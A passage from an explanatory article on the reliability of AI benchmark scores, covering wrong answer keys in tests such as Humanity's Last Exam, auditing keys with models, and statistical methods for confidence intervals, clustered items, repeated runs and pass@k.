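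The test's makers then ran their own check on a health-focused subset and got a lower figure of 18%, which is still nearly one answer in five. They noted that it would rise to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to count an answer as wrong. So the rule for settling disagreements between experts explains a good part of the dispute.

Hasty review was part of the cause. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. But the selection rule was probably a bigger cause. A question could enter the test only if the leading models at the time failed it, and a question with a wrong answer key passes that filter almost automatically, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

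A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 5% of the roughly 70,000 attempts to stump the models, or 3,500, had a wrong answer in the key, and all of these reached human review. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions reviewed. The reviewers would then have had to catch most of them while spending a few minutes on each question.

The physics questions seem to be at least as bad. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only questions, and it failed 98. The auditors attributed 86 of those failures to a faulty question or answer key, four to the marking and eight to the model, so at least 43% of the 202 questions had a fault in the question or its key.

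Several groups have produced cleaner versions of "Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE). FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller vetted set of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Scores rose substantially on HLE-Verified, a 2026 revision, after experts corrected the questions. The official refined version is the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond. An HLE score therefore means little unless the tester names the version.

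### When the agent corrects the experts

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided the filtering problem in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. They kept the problems that agents could solve because they wanted to give a fair picture of such work, not to make the agents look bad.

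Physics answers are often formulas, but Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers, which a simple script can mark. Using a language model to judge whether formulas matched the key would have added another source of error. One contributor, for example, had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The team added values for quantities such as the particle's speed and the strength of its interaction with light, and asked for the rate at two masses.

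With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but the team went back to the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected answer matched Astra's. Each such error lowers the score on a 50-item test by two percentage points, so without this check the published score would have been noticeably lower, and the team might have drawn wrong conclusions about which problems were difficult for the model.

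The one remaining failure is also a little doubtful. No agent solved the problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution plays on the question's wording. They kept the problem because researchers sometimes face similarly imprecise data, though a stricter team might have dropped it. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and the team accepted any convention the agents had used.

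### Using strong models to audit a key

Models can now outperform the people who wrote the answer key, so it makes sense to have them check it. They are good at finding arithmetic slips, missing assumptions and equivalent answers that a script has rejected. They also do the tedious work of solving several hundred problems from scratch. The FrontierMath review would have been very expensive with mathematicians alone.

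Automated checks don't catch everything. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks, with an automated pipeline and human software engineers. The pipeline examined models' attempts and failures and flagged 200 tasks as broken (27%), while the engineers identified 249 (34%). A model's flag is best treated as a reason for an expert to look, which is how Epoch AI used flags in its own review.

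Another screen takes less work because it needs only old results. Stanford AI Lab researchers looked for invalid questions by checking which models had answered each question correctly. For example, a question that weak models get right and strong ones get wrong is worth checking. They measured what share of all the invalid questions appeared among the first k on a method's list of suspects. If a test has 10 invalid questions and the first 20 suspects include six of them, the figure is 60%. Their methods did much better than simple baselines, but each one soon stopped finding new errors. Different methods found different invalid questions, so it helps to combine them.

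The biggest danger with any of these audits is reviewing only the items that a model missed. This saves a lot of expert time but leaves in place every wrong key that the model matched. Suppose two agents take the 198-question test with 10 wrong keys. Agent A answers 177 of the 188 sound questions correctly, matches three of the wrong keys and gives the true answer to the other seven. Agent B answers 174 of the sound questions correctly and gives the true answer to all ten questions with wrong keys.

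| Key used for marking | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 180 (90.9%) | 174 (87.9%) |
| After reviewing only A's misses (7 keys fixed) | 187 (94.4%) | 181 (91.4%) |
| After reviewing every item (10 keys fixed) | 184 (92.9%) | 184 (92.9%) |

The agents are equally good, but a review of A's misses leaves A six points ahead and raises its score above the true value. Reviewing both agents' misses would fix this in this case, because B missed all ten, but it wouldn't catch a wrong key that both agents matched.

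In four of their six audits, Ansari and colleagues checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed, then removed the faulty ones. This left 116 questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and the model had already been marked correct on 104 of them. In fresh runs on the 116, it averaged 78.7%, up from 47.3% on the full set. Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to 75.7%. The gap between the two models grew from 0.3 to 3 points, and the way the auditors chose the questions could easily explain that.

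The large overall rise is more trustworthy, because two other audits didn't depend on the model's mistakes. The auditors checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and found errors in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. For CritPt, they couldn't see the official answers, so they solved 56 of its 70 problems themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against their answers before they repaired any questions, compared with the 32.3% Artificial Analysis had reported on the full 70. Each problem had only one reviewer, so some of the new answers may be wrong too, but Anthropic's separate corrections to CritPt led to a similarly high score of 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

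Maintainers who can't review every item should at least add to their review a random sample of the items that models got "right". If experts check 30 of these and find no errors, the error rate among the rest could still be as high as about 10%, so a small sample can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a modest one. A match between a model's answer and the key is stronger evidence that the key is right when the answer is hard to guess. If a model and an expert independently arrive at the same long number, both are very probably right, whereas two people guessing among four options agree a quarter of the time. The answers may not be independent if a similar model helped write the key, because both models may make the same mistake. Some contributors to TheoPhysEval, for example, used AI tools to work out their solutions.

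## Choosing the number of questions

Even with a perfect answer key, a short test gives an imprecise score. An agent that solves 24 of 30 contest problems (80%) might solve 21 or 27 of another 30 of the same kind. Benchmark makers can estimate this spread before they write any questions, and readers can work it out from a published score and the number of questions.

### What the score estimates

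How uncertain a score is depends on what people use it for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, an agent's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If you only want the agent's accuracy on the 30 AIME problems, the choice of problems adds no uncertainty, because the agent has tried them all. Its answers can still vary between runs, which the next section covers. But most people who cite an AIME score want to know how the agent would do on other problems.

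Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption is useful but not literally true of the AIME, because its writers choose problems to give a mix of topics and difficulties. That probably makes one year's contest more like the next than two random draws would be. But a whole contest can also turn out harder than the last one, and no formula that uses only one year's results can account for that.

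### From a score to an interval

Suppose an agent would correctly answer a share p of all the questions in the population. Each item then earns 1 point with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates:

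SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true value of p is unknown, so testers use the measured score in its place. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Testers can use this curve because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normal.

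For 24 correct answers out of 30, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 14.3 points, or about 66% to 94%. An agent at the bottom of that range fails about one problem in three, and an agent at the top about one in 17.

A score of 94% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond is much more precise, at plus or minus 3.3 points, mostly because the test is longer. The same score on 30 questions would have a margin of 8.5 points. The rest of the difference comes from p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.

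A quicker check is to calculate how much one item changes the score. One item is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME, 2.4 on the 41 private Tier 4 problems and 0.5 on GPQA Diamond. *BudgetBench* (2026), a test of how well agents manage their memory, reports that one answer moves the score by 11 points on a set of nine items.

People often rank models on differences of about one item. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), five versions of one model scored between 8.2% and 12.0% on AIME 2026, a spread of about 1.1 problems. The paper reports its own version as second best there, by 0.2 points, or 6% of one problem. The five could well have ranked in a different order on another 30 problems. The paper has better evidence elsewhere, including a rise from 13% to 44% on a set of 300 proof problems.

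The same model can also score quite differently on two years of the same contest. *STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-8B scored 76.25% on AIME 2024 and 67.50% on AIME 2025. The standard error of the gap between two single-run scores like these is about 12 points, and averaging over several runs, as *STEPS* did, would reduce it somewhat. The 8.75-point gap could therefore easily be luck, but the two scores can't rule out that the 2025 contest was harder or that the model had seen more of the 2024 problems in training.

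### Where the usual interval breaks down

If an agent solves all 30 problems, its score has a standard error of √(1 × 0/30), which is zero. The usual interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the agent could never fail a problem of this kind. On any test with at least 14 items, the interval extends past 100% whenever the agent misses one, two or three. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41 on Tier 4 gives an interval of 92.8% to 102.3%.

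The interval also leaves out the true accuracy too often, a fault that is harder to see. Take an agent that would solve 90% of all AIME-style problems. On a 30-problem contest, it has an 18% chance of solving 29 or 30. With 29, the interval starts at 90.2%, just above the true value, and with 30 it has no width. Including a few more misses from very low scores, the "95%" interval contains the true accuracy only 81% of the time.

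Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this systematically (CLT is the central limit theorem). Their method was to simulate agents whose true accuracy they knew:

1. They drew 100 true accuracies, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely.
2. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. That made 80,000 simulated tests.
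3. They calculated intervals for every test by several methods.
4. They counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy.

With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell well short of 95%. The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in a perfect score, since every resample of 30 correct answers is also 30 correct answers.

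Two other methods did well, and both are easy to use. The first is the Wilson interval. The usual method works out the standard error from the measured score, while Wilson's takes each possible true accuracy p in turn, works out the standard error for that p, and keeps p if the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of it. For a measured score s and z = 1.96, the values it keeps are:

[s + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n)) × √(4n·s(1 − s) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

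For 24 out of 30, the Wilson interval is about 63% to 90%. It extends further below the 80% score than above it, because a true accuracy somewhat below the score is more plausible than one equally far above. For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which with 30 questions is 30/33.84, or about 89%. For the example agent with a true accuracy of 90%, Wilson intervals contain the true value 97% of the time.

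The second method is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, then updates on the results. After k correct answers out of n, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). Here that is Beta(25, 7), whose middle 95% runs from 62.5% to 90.4%, almost the same as Wilson's interval.

| Result | Value of one item | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
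|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 24 of 30 | 3.3 points | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| AIME, 30 of 30 | 3.3 points | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Tier 4, 40 of 41 | 2.4 points | 92.8% to 102.3% | 87.4% to 99.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, 186 of 198 | 0.5 points | 90.6% to 97.3% | 89.7% to 96.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues found these faults in real results too. They calculated intervals for models on one 15-problem AIME paper, and for agents on 20 tasks that required spelling out strings by calling a separate tool for each letter. In both cases, some of the usual intervals had zero width and others extended outside the 0–100% range.

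Miller recommends the usual standard error for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions, but they deliberately set no minimum because the number needed depends on the test. They argue for switching to the alternatives anyway, because these take no more effort and are no worse on long tests. As the table shows, the choice of method hardly matters for GPQA Diamond, but it matters a lot for a high score on AIME or Tier 4.

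The Bayesian method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, although nobody thinks a leading model is as likely to score 5% on AIME as 95%. Bowyer and colleagues checked the effect of this assumption by keeping it in their analysis of simulated agents whose accuracies clustered around 83%. The resulting intervals were somewhat too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the tests got longer. They were generally still at least as reliable as the usual intervals.

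### Questions that come in families

All these formulas assume the items are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or programming tasks from one software project. If an agent gets one item in a group right, it will probably get the others right too, so each additional item provides less new information.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if items in the same group are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if the agent always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. With m items in each group, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

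design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Grouping items multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect. With ten items per group and a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 7.66. The standard error is therefore 2.8 times as large, and 100 such items give about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

These values come from Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school word problems in which each template produces many variants with different details. Qiu then simulated 1,000 tests for each of four designs. Every test had 100 problems and the same mix of difficulty, but the designs used different numbers of templates.

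| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Usual 95% intervals that contained the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula uses only the score and the number of items. With ten templates, it was wrong about half the time.

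The standard deviation was 3.5 times as large in the last row as in the first, whereas the design effect predicts a ratio of 2.8. Qiu traced the gap to the first row, where each test used 100 templates, a large share of those available. Any two such tests therefore had many templates in common, so scores varied unusually little from test to test. A fuller formula that accounted for this overlap predicted a ratio of 3.49, and Qiu measured 3.52 on questions held out from the estimate.

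Other benchmarks have a much lower ρ. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, it was typically about 0.03. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. The value of ρ also varies between agents, so the 0.74 from a small model on school problems shouldn't be applied to a frontier model on a harder test.

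One of two ways to correct a confidence interval for grouping is to use clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends. They estimate the correlation between items in the same group from the results. For each pair of items in a group, the tester multiplies their deviations from the average score. The tester then adds up these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by n², where n is the total number of items, and adds the result to the squared standard error. On MGSM, which has 250 school problems, each in ten languages, this correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it tripled the standard error.

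This method needs a good number of groups. Qiu tried a related method, which resamples whole groups from the test. Its intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, but only 53% with two software projects. With one project it never worked, because every resample was the same project. The alternative is to estimate ρ from other data, such as earlier agents' results on the same benchmark, and widen the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests, the widened intervals contained the target between 93% and 98% of the time on GSM-Symbolic, and about 94% of the time on SWE-bench.

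Not every grouping is a family in this sense. Qiu also grouped the problems of MATH-500, a general mathematics test, by subject and difficulty. When simulated tests contained random mixes of these groups, scores varied a lot, which the design effect predicted fairly well. When Qiu fixed the mix, the extra variation disappeared. Benchmark makers can therefore deal with topics and difficulty levels by deciding in advance how many items to have of each. This doesn't work for variants of a single idea, so they need more ideas instead.

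### Planning the number of items

To plan a test, turn the formula for the usual interval around. For a margin of plus or minus h at an expected accuracy of p, the number of independent items is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

| Margin wanted | Expected accuracy 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 97 | 62 | 35 |
| ± 5 points | 385 | 246 | 139 |
| ± 3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 385 |
| ± 2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 865 |

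Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The expected accuracy can come from a trial run or from similar agents' results. If neither is available, 50% is the safe choice because it requires the most items. The formula is rough when it implies only three or four wrong answers, as in the top right cell, so such a plan is worth checking with the Wilson formula.

Each GPQA Diamond question cost roughly $600 to make. At that rate, a margin of error of 3 points at 80% accuracy would cost about $410,000. A team with a fixed budget may do better to accept a wide confidence interval and publish it. Adding questions also wouldn't fix the error from wrong answer keys, which shift the score by about the same amount however long the test is.

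Writing several variants of each problem reduces the number of ideas a team needs but increases the number of items. Suppose a team wants a margin of 5 points at 80% accuracy, which takes 246 independent items. If it writes three variants of each idea and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2, so it needs 492 items based on 164 ideas. That is 82 fewer ideas, but 246 more items to check and run. This could be worthwhile if ideas are hard to come up with and variants take almost no work. The benefit of adding more variants shrinks quickly. With ρ at 0.74, as in GSM-Symbolic, going from five variants per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

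Qiu gives a similar example with measured values. A team can use 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The fuller formula predicts 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with ten, so only the first two options meet the target. Measuring ρ took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the planned test. This is worthwhile only if the team will reuse the result or can get it from earlier runs without making new calls.

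*BudgetBench* suggests small trial runs of 30 to 50 items per task for coarse comparisons with wide intervals. Its main run had 89 items per task, and it warns that presenting tight intervals from a single run of that size would create "false precision".

The table above addresses only the precision of a single score. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) points out that choosing between two agents is a different problem, because the evaluator must also decide what difference matters and which mistakes are acceptable. The number of questions needed for a comparison also depends on how often the two agents fail the same questions, which the next section covers.

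### Testing on part of a larger benchmark

Sometimes the questions already exist but running them is expensive, especially with agents that take many steps per question, so the tester may want to use only some of them. If the tester picks n questions at random from a benchmark of N and only wants to estimate the score on the full benchmark, the usual standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N). For example, if an agent scores 80% on 100 random questions from the 448-question version of GPQA, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points for its score on all 448 questions and 7.8 points for its accuracy on questions of that kind in general.

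Several methods are meant to improve on random sampling by choosing more informative items. They use earlier models' results on the full benchmark to cluster items that models tend to get right or wrong together, then take one item from each cluster. Items from larger clusters have to count for more, so the unweighted share of correct answers on such a subset isn't a fair estimate of accuracy.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested these methods with results from hundreds of open models. They used most of the models to choose the subsets, then checked whether the subsets ranked pairs of the other models in the same order as the full benchmark. They measured the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest gap in full-benchmark score at which the subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

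With only ten items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on the exam collection MMLU, or less than 6.5 points apart on GPQA. For MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, they report these minimum detectable differences:

| Method | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |

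Methods more elaborate than random sampling help most when the subset is tiny. From about 250 items upwards, random sampling did about as well, and every method could detect differences of 2 points or less. Anchor Points was the worst method at 1,000 items, probably because its clusters had become very uneven. On GPQA, random sampling matched the other methods at 200 items, but Yauney and colleagues had split the benchmark in half, so those 200 were nearly all of the 224 questions available.

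Whether a subset is good enough depends on how close the models are. In a group of 32 models of similar size, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. A subset of 25 questions had a minimum detectable difference of at least 5 points whichever method chose it, so it couldn't reliably order those pairs. It would still be enough to distinguish a very weak model from a strong one. Even for pairs that differ by more than the minimum, the 80% threshold allows up to one wrong order in five.

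A tester can also choose questions during the test. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' results to predict which questions would reduce the uncertainty most, then corrects for the uneven selection so that the confidence intervals stay valid. In the paper's experiments, this method needed as few as a fifth as many questions as random sampling for an interval of the same width. Like the subset methods, it estimates the score on the full benchmark, so it leaves uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

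tinyBenchmarks relies on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In a common version, an agent of ability θ answers an item correctly with this probability:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates agents just below that level from those just above it. An item's information about an agent is a²P(1 − P), where P is the agent's chance of answering correctly. Information is highest when P is 50%. About five items with a P of 95% give as much information as one item with a P of 50% and the same a. An old test with many easy questions therefore measures a strong agent poorly, even if the test is long.

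The theory assumes that one or a few abilities account for how agents do on all the items. It also assumes that once ability is known, an agent's result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another, which is false for variants of the same problem. Finally, it assumes that each item's difficulty is the same for every agent. This is false if an agent saw the answer in training, or if it has Python for a problem that a short script can solve.

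Fitting such a model also takes a lot of data. Yauney and colleagues in most cases chose their subsets using results from 300 earlier models, and the models they tested on GPQA scored only 21% to 45%. A new private benchmark may have 41 items and results from a dozen agents. That is far too little data to estimate each item's difficulty well, so its maintainers should run every item.

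## Repeating runs and comparing two agents

An agent can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, so its score can vary by chance even when a tester runs every item. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, and one different token early in a run can lead to a different approach. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

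Scores on a whole test vary less than results on single items, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models, each in two harnesses and at two randomness settings, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Within each combination, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single run may be due to luck alone. On a 30-item test with similarly uncertain items, the spread would be about four times as wide, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

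### Luck with the items and luck with the runs

A score is uncertain both because the test could have contained other items and because the agent could have answered these items differently. Miller separates the two. If a tester runs n items K times each, the variance of the average score is:

(between-item variance)/n + (within-item variance)/(nK)

The between-item variance measures how much the agent's chance of success, p, differs from one item to the next. The within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the items. An item adds the most to this average when the agent solves it half the time, and nothing when the agent always or never solves it.

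Suppose an agent always solves 15 of 30 problems, solves nine of them half the time and never solves the other six. Its expected score is 19.5/30, or 65%. The within-item variance is 9 × 0.25/30, or 0.075. The between-item variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, which is 17.25/30 − 0.65², or 0.1525. These are the standard errors:

| Runs per problem (K) | As a measure of problems of this kind | As a measure of these 30 problems only |
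|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 7.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 16 | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| No limit | 7.1 points | 0 |

The middle column is the one to use for estimating how well the agent does on problems of this kind. Extra runs barely help with that estimate, because the standard error would still be 7.1 points even if the agent's exact success rate on each of these 30 problems were known. Running 60 problems once each would lower it to 6.2 points, with an eighth as many runs as 30 problems 16 times each.

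The right-hand column is for someone who cares only about these 30 problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. The column also applies to a tester trying to reproduce someone else's score on the same items. Wang criticizes some researchers for reporting only the spread between runs when they want to draw conclusions about an ability. In this example, they would report an error of 1.3 points when the relevant one is 7.2.

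With real results, the tester can calculate the middle column by averaging each item's K marks, taking the standard deviation of the 30 averages and dividing by √30. Treating all 480 marks as independent is a common mistake, and here it would give a standard error of only 2.2 points. For the right-hand column, the tester estimates each item's run-to-run variance as p(1 − p)/(K − 1), where p is the item's observed share of successes, then adds up the variances, takes the square root and divides by 30.

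Vals AI ran each of its 60 AIME questions eight times because the test is short. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, failed nine of its 480 attempts. If it failed nine different questions once each, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on problems of this kind is about 0.6 points. If it failed one question all eight times and another once, the standard error is 1.7 points. In either case, GPT 5.2's 1.25-point deficit could be due to luck.

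### Why setting the temperature to zero doesn't help

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but runs can still differ. Computers round the numbers they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks.

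In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, varying the type and number of processors and how many requests they handled at once. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's AIME 2024 scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the set-ups when it used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation with BF16 was only about 1 point. A tester who reaches a model through a company's servers usually can't choose the number format.

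Bjarnason and colleagues show how a tiny difference between runs can lead to a different result. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file for the code it had to change, and the other searched a whole folder. The first put its edit in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

Lowering the temperature can also make the agent worse. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models in that study, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness. Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this may only shift the variance from between runs to between items. If a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, then at temperature 0 it would always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated runs would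 give the same results, but scores would differ more between items, and more runs can't reduce that part of the error. Miller gives an example in which the between-item variance triples.

### Average accuracy, pass@k and majority vote

Once testers have several runs per item, they can summarize them in different ways. Many papers call average accuracy pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If an agent solved an item in c of m runs, the usual estimate is:

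pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k runs drawn from the m are all failures. With three successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over all items. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts are correct. Majority voting marks only the agent's most common answer across several runs.

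The agent from the 30-problem example would get all of these scores:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 65% |
| pass@4 | 78% |
| pass^4 | 52% |
| Majority vote over many runs | Between 65% and 80% |

How much voting helps depends on how much the agent's wrong answers vary. If its wrong answers to each of the nine uncertain problems differ from run to run, the right answer nearly always wins and the score approaches 80%. If it makes the same mistake each time it gets a problem wrong, each vote is a coin toss and the score stays at about 65%. Voting can lower a score if an agent gives the right answer in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%.

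Comparing one agent's pass@k or majority vote with another's average accuracy is therefore a poor way to tell which is better. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 34.4% average accuracy, 52.9% pass@5 and 15.5% pass^5 for a single agent. Pass@k is especially misleading on multiple-choice tests. Blind guessing on GPQA Diamond averages 25% accuracy but has a pass@10 of 94%.

Pass@k is a reasonable choice when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with code that must pass a set of tests. Pass^k suits jobs where even one failure is a serious problem. Taking a majority vote over several attempts is legitimate, but the vote then counts as part of the agent, and the other agent in the comparison should get the same number of attempts.

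An improvement can also raise one of these scores while barely changing another. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepScaleR, a small model trained further by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), with the model it started from. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR scored 9.0 points higher in average accuracy but only 0.2 points higher in pass@10. The training apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

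Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue against using pass@k to rank models, because its rankings take many runs to settle. Their alternative applies the Bayesian method from the previous section to each item separately. After c successes in K runs, the estimate for the item is q = (c + 1)/(K + 2). The score is the average of these estimates, and its standard deviation is:

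(1/n) × √(sum of q(1 − q)/(K + 3) over the items)

If the example agent ran 16 times and solved each of the nine uncertain problems in exactly eight runs, its score would be 63.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The score is slightly below the agent's average accuracy of 65% because the method doesn't treat 16 successes out of 16 as proof that an agent will never fail. When all the agents have the same number of runs, the method ranks them as average accuracy does. Its advantage is an error estimate that works with few runs and never drops to zero. But the estimate covers only random variation between runs, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the earlier table.

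Hariri and colleagues ran 11 open models 80 times each on four contests. The ranking by their method reached its final order after an average of 44 runs on HMMT 2025 and 27 on BrUMO 2025, two university-run contests. The best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the "final order" was their own method's ranking after 80 runs, and pass@k measures something else. Even so, a stable ranking can take dozens of runs, and on AIME 2025 the order often hadn't settled after 80. In a simulation with 30 questions, it took 199 runs to be 95% confident that a model with a true score of 62.1% was better than one with 60.8%.

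### How much the settings matter

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores depend on choices that papers often don't report. They tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 40 problems of AMC 2023, which is an easier contest, and MATH-500. They first ran each model 20 times, changing only the seed, the number that initializes the random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a range between runs, because independent answers to 30 questions can't have a true standard deviation above about 9 points. Even so, one run clearly wasn't enough, and they recommend at least ten on tests this short.

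They also found that moving the temperature between 0 and 1 changed scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits the model to the most probable tokens, changed them by up to 8. Running the same model on five computing clusters produced differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Switching between two evaluation packages made no difference to one model but lowered another's score from 22.2% to 17.7%, though with only three seeds the drop could be chance. Scores also fell when models ran out of output tokens, and when the prompt left out the message format the models were trained on.

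*Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) averaged scores over 64 runs, which makes smaller effects visible. Public copies of AIME treat diagrams differently, and the choice of copy changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than 2 points.

On GPQA Diamond, changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Some evaluation software always puts the right answer first, and models scored highest with that placement. Using it, Sun and colleagues measured scores 2 to 7 points higher than the developer had reported for the same four models, and the placement probably explains part of the difference. A tester should shuffle the options and give every agent the same shuffled versions.

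These effects are large enough to be mistaken for a breakthrough. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to one small model, R1-Distill-1.5B. They ran each model ten times on the same software and hardware. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
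| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

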